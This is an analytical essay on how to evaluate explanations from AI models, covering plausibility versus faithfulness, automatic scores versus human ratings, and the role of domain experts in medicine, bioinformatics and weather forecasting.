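Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, accept that people will always judge explanations by plausibility and ask how plausibility should be used. They oppose designing methods to make explanations as plausible as possible. If the explanations for wrong decisions are as convincing as those for right ones, people can't tell which decisions to reject, and a doctor working with the AI will do no better than the AI alone.

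They propose instead that plausibility should correlate with the quality of the decision. Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor accepts only answers with a plausible explanation. If 90% of the explanations are plausible whether or not the answer is right, the doctor accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right, the same as without the explanations. If 90% of the explanations for right answers are plausible but only 20% of those for wrong answers are, the doctor accepts 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 95% of the accepted answers are right.

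Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation program would do extremely well by this measure. Jin and colleagues can exclude it only because they also require explanations to be faithful, which needs a separate test. The measure also suits medicine better than discovery, because it counts a correct answer with an implausible explanation as a fault. A network would produce that combination if it forecast correctly by using a real influence that nobody knows about.

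Jin and colleagues' work with neurosurgeons shows how plausibility helps a reader interpret an explanation. Surgeons who graded brain tumours with the help of heatmaps preferred heatmaps that missed some important regions to heatmaps that highlighted unexpected ones. A heatmap shows only which regions the model used, so the surgeon has to work out which feature of the tumour a region shows and what grade that feature indicates. For an unexpected region, the surgeon has no medical knowledge to draw on. Jin and colleagues conclude that explanations need to include more information about what the model found in a region. Making heatmaps match surgeons' expectations would not provide that information.

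Since experiments with people are expensive, Jin and colleagues suggest computing plausibility beforehand from agreement with human annotations. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) makes this look less promising. Schuff and colleagues studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia extracts and list the sentences supporting each answer. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by how well their answers and sentences match the ones people marked as right in advance. Schuff and colleagues had 75 online workers rate ten of the systems and five artificial ones, such as one that gave right answers with random sentences. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the workers' ratings were below 0.5.

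The correlations between the ratings and the main leaderboard score also declined over time, and some became negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They may be right, but only five people rated each system, and ten real systems spread over several years are weak evidence of a trend.

Agreement with annotations and subjective ratings are both supposed to capture plausibility, so the weak correlations suggest that plausibility is not a single quality. Schuff and colleagues assumed that the explanations were faithful, so their study can't show which of the two is the better guide to correctness. They conclude that evaluation must always include people. Ratings are worth collecting even though they are a poor indicator of performance, because, as they point out, people won't use an explanation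 they dislike, however much it would help them.

### Experts as critics

Goh, Polster and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence*, call the expert "the last line of defence". They argue that expert judgement is indispensable because attribution methods can be unstable and can produce after-the-fact justifications for a model's output. Suppose a model classifies tissue by gene activity, and an explanation highlights housekeeping genes, which are active in nearly every cell. A biologist might realise that the model has learned which samples the laboratory processed together rather than which are diseased.

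Explanations are unreliable, so something has to check them, though it doesn't follow that experts can. But Goh and colleagues want experts to do more than approve what they see. They want them to design experiments that disturb the system, and to treat a highlighted gene as a candidate for investigation. This uses expertise to produce a test, and is close to what Leavitt and Morcos recommend.

Their minimum standard is more questionable. Before anyone acts on a result, they want experts to confirm that the top features are biologically plausible, test the model on at least one outside group of patients, and report the uncertainty of each prediction. Only the plausibility check concerns the explanation, and it could reject exactly the findings that would be new. Schwartz and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 600,000 publications in which a handful of human proteins had thousands of papers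 each, while hundreds had none. An expert can hardly judge whether a role for one of the unstudied proteins is plausible. It would be safer to investigate an implausible feature with an experiment than to reject the result because of it.

A weather forecasting tool shows what experts contribute in practice. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with Korean meteorologists on a network that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. Over a year they held sixteen online meetings and three consultations with outside experts. The forecasters wanted to know how well the network does in different types of rainfall, why it made a forecast, and how confident it is, whereas a researcher working alone might have supplied only a heatmap.

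Kim and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients because it did best on a deletion test, then had experts examine heatmaps of extreme rainfall. One heatmap seemed to match moist air rising along a mountain range. Another was bright at the edge of the radar's range, probably because the storm was arriving from outside it, and they classed this as an artefact. But a network that can't see the storm may rely on the edge of the image, in which case the heatmap is correct about the network. They had also picked cases with recognisable weather patterns to match against the heatmaps, which makes agreement easier to find.

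Kim and colleagues got their more informative result by combining computation with expert knowledge. Averaged over 75 samples, the heatmaps showed that the network uses radar data from up to about 150 km away. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so they suspect that the network's forecasts for three hours or more ahead may be guesses. Researchers can test this, for example by training a network that can use data from farther away and comparing the two networks' forecasts for those hours.

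Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built a display that puts several explanations of one model side by side so that experts can see where the explanations conflict. They tried it on a model that classifies where a weather model and observations disagree about ice in clouds. Two specialists in visualisation and one in meteorological data tested the display. All three strongly agreed they would use it on other data, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

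Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe their evaluation as formative, meant to improve the tool, and a panel of three is reasonable for that. If a problem troubles half of all users, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of three people will run into it. The meteorologist, for example, had trouble relating the model's rules to the attribution scores, while the specialists with a background in explainable AI found this easier.

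Approval from such a panel is much weaker evidence. If only half of all specialists would want to use the tool, all three members of a panel would still say yes one time in eight, and people who agree to test a tool may view it more favourably than most. The study included only one meteorologist, so its results can't be generalised to meteorologists as a group. It also didn't measure whether the display helped anyone detect a wrong prediction or a wrong explanation.

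### Where the disagreement is real

Much of the argument disappears once each activity has its own question.

| Question | Suitable evidence from people | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will people want to use the explanation? | Subjective ratings | Whether it helps them or is correct |
| Does it help people do a particular job? | Task-based study with a placebo and realistic users | Whether it is correct about the model |
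| Does it conflict with anything known, and what should researchers test next? | Criticism from experts | Whether an explanation without visible faults is correct |

None of the three can show on its own that an explanation is correct about the model, and almost none of these researchers claim otherwise. Suh and colleagues themselves complain about yes-or-no ratings, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider user performance important for judging usefulness.

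They still disagree about what matters most. Pičulin and colleagues want researchers to rely less on functional evaluation because they care about the value of explanations to society. That priority is sensible for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but a climatologist who wants to know which waters the Seattle network used would learn very little from a study of how 200 members of the public respond to the heatmap.

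Whether an explanation has to be faithful also depends on its use. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that it may not need to be when someone is only deciding whether to rely on a particular output. The punctuation program would serve that person well, but it would be useless to a linguist who wanted to publish the highlighted words as clues to how people express approval.

The main factual question is whether scientists can recognise a wrong explanation in their own field. Goh and colleagues assume that they often can, Jacovi and Goldberg assume that they can't, and neither paper measures it. A panel of three would be enough to start measuring it. Researchers could build an artificial climate with a known formula, give three climatologists an outline of how it works, and show each of them 20 correct heatmaps and 20 altered ones in random order. An expert who approved 18 of the correct heatmaps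 and 4 of the altered ones would be as discerning as the better of the two imaginary groups in the earlier calculation, and one who approved 10 correct and 8 altered would be as discerning as the worse group. The results would apply only to those three people and to an ocean simpler than the real one, but they would provide some evidence on a question that both papers answer by assumption.
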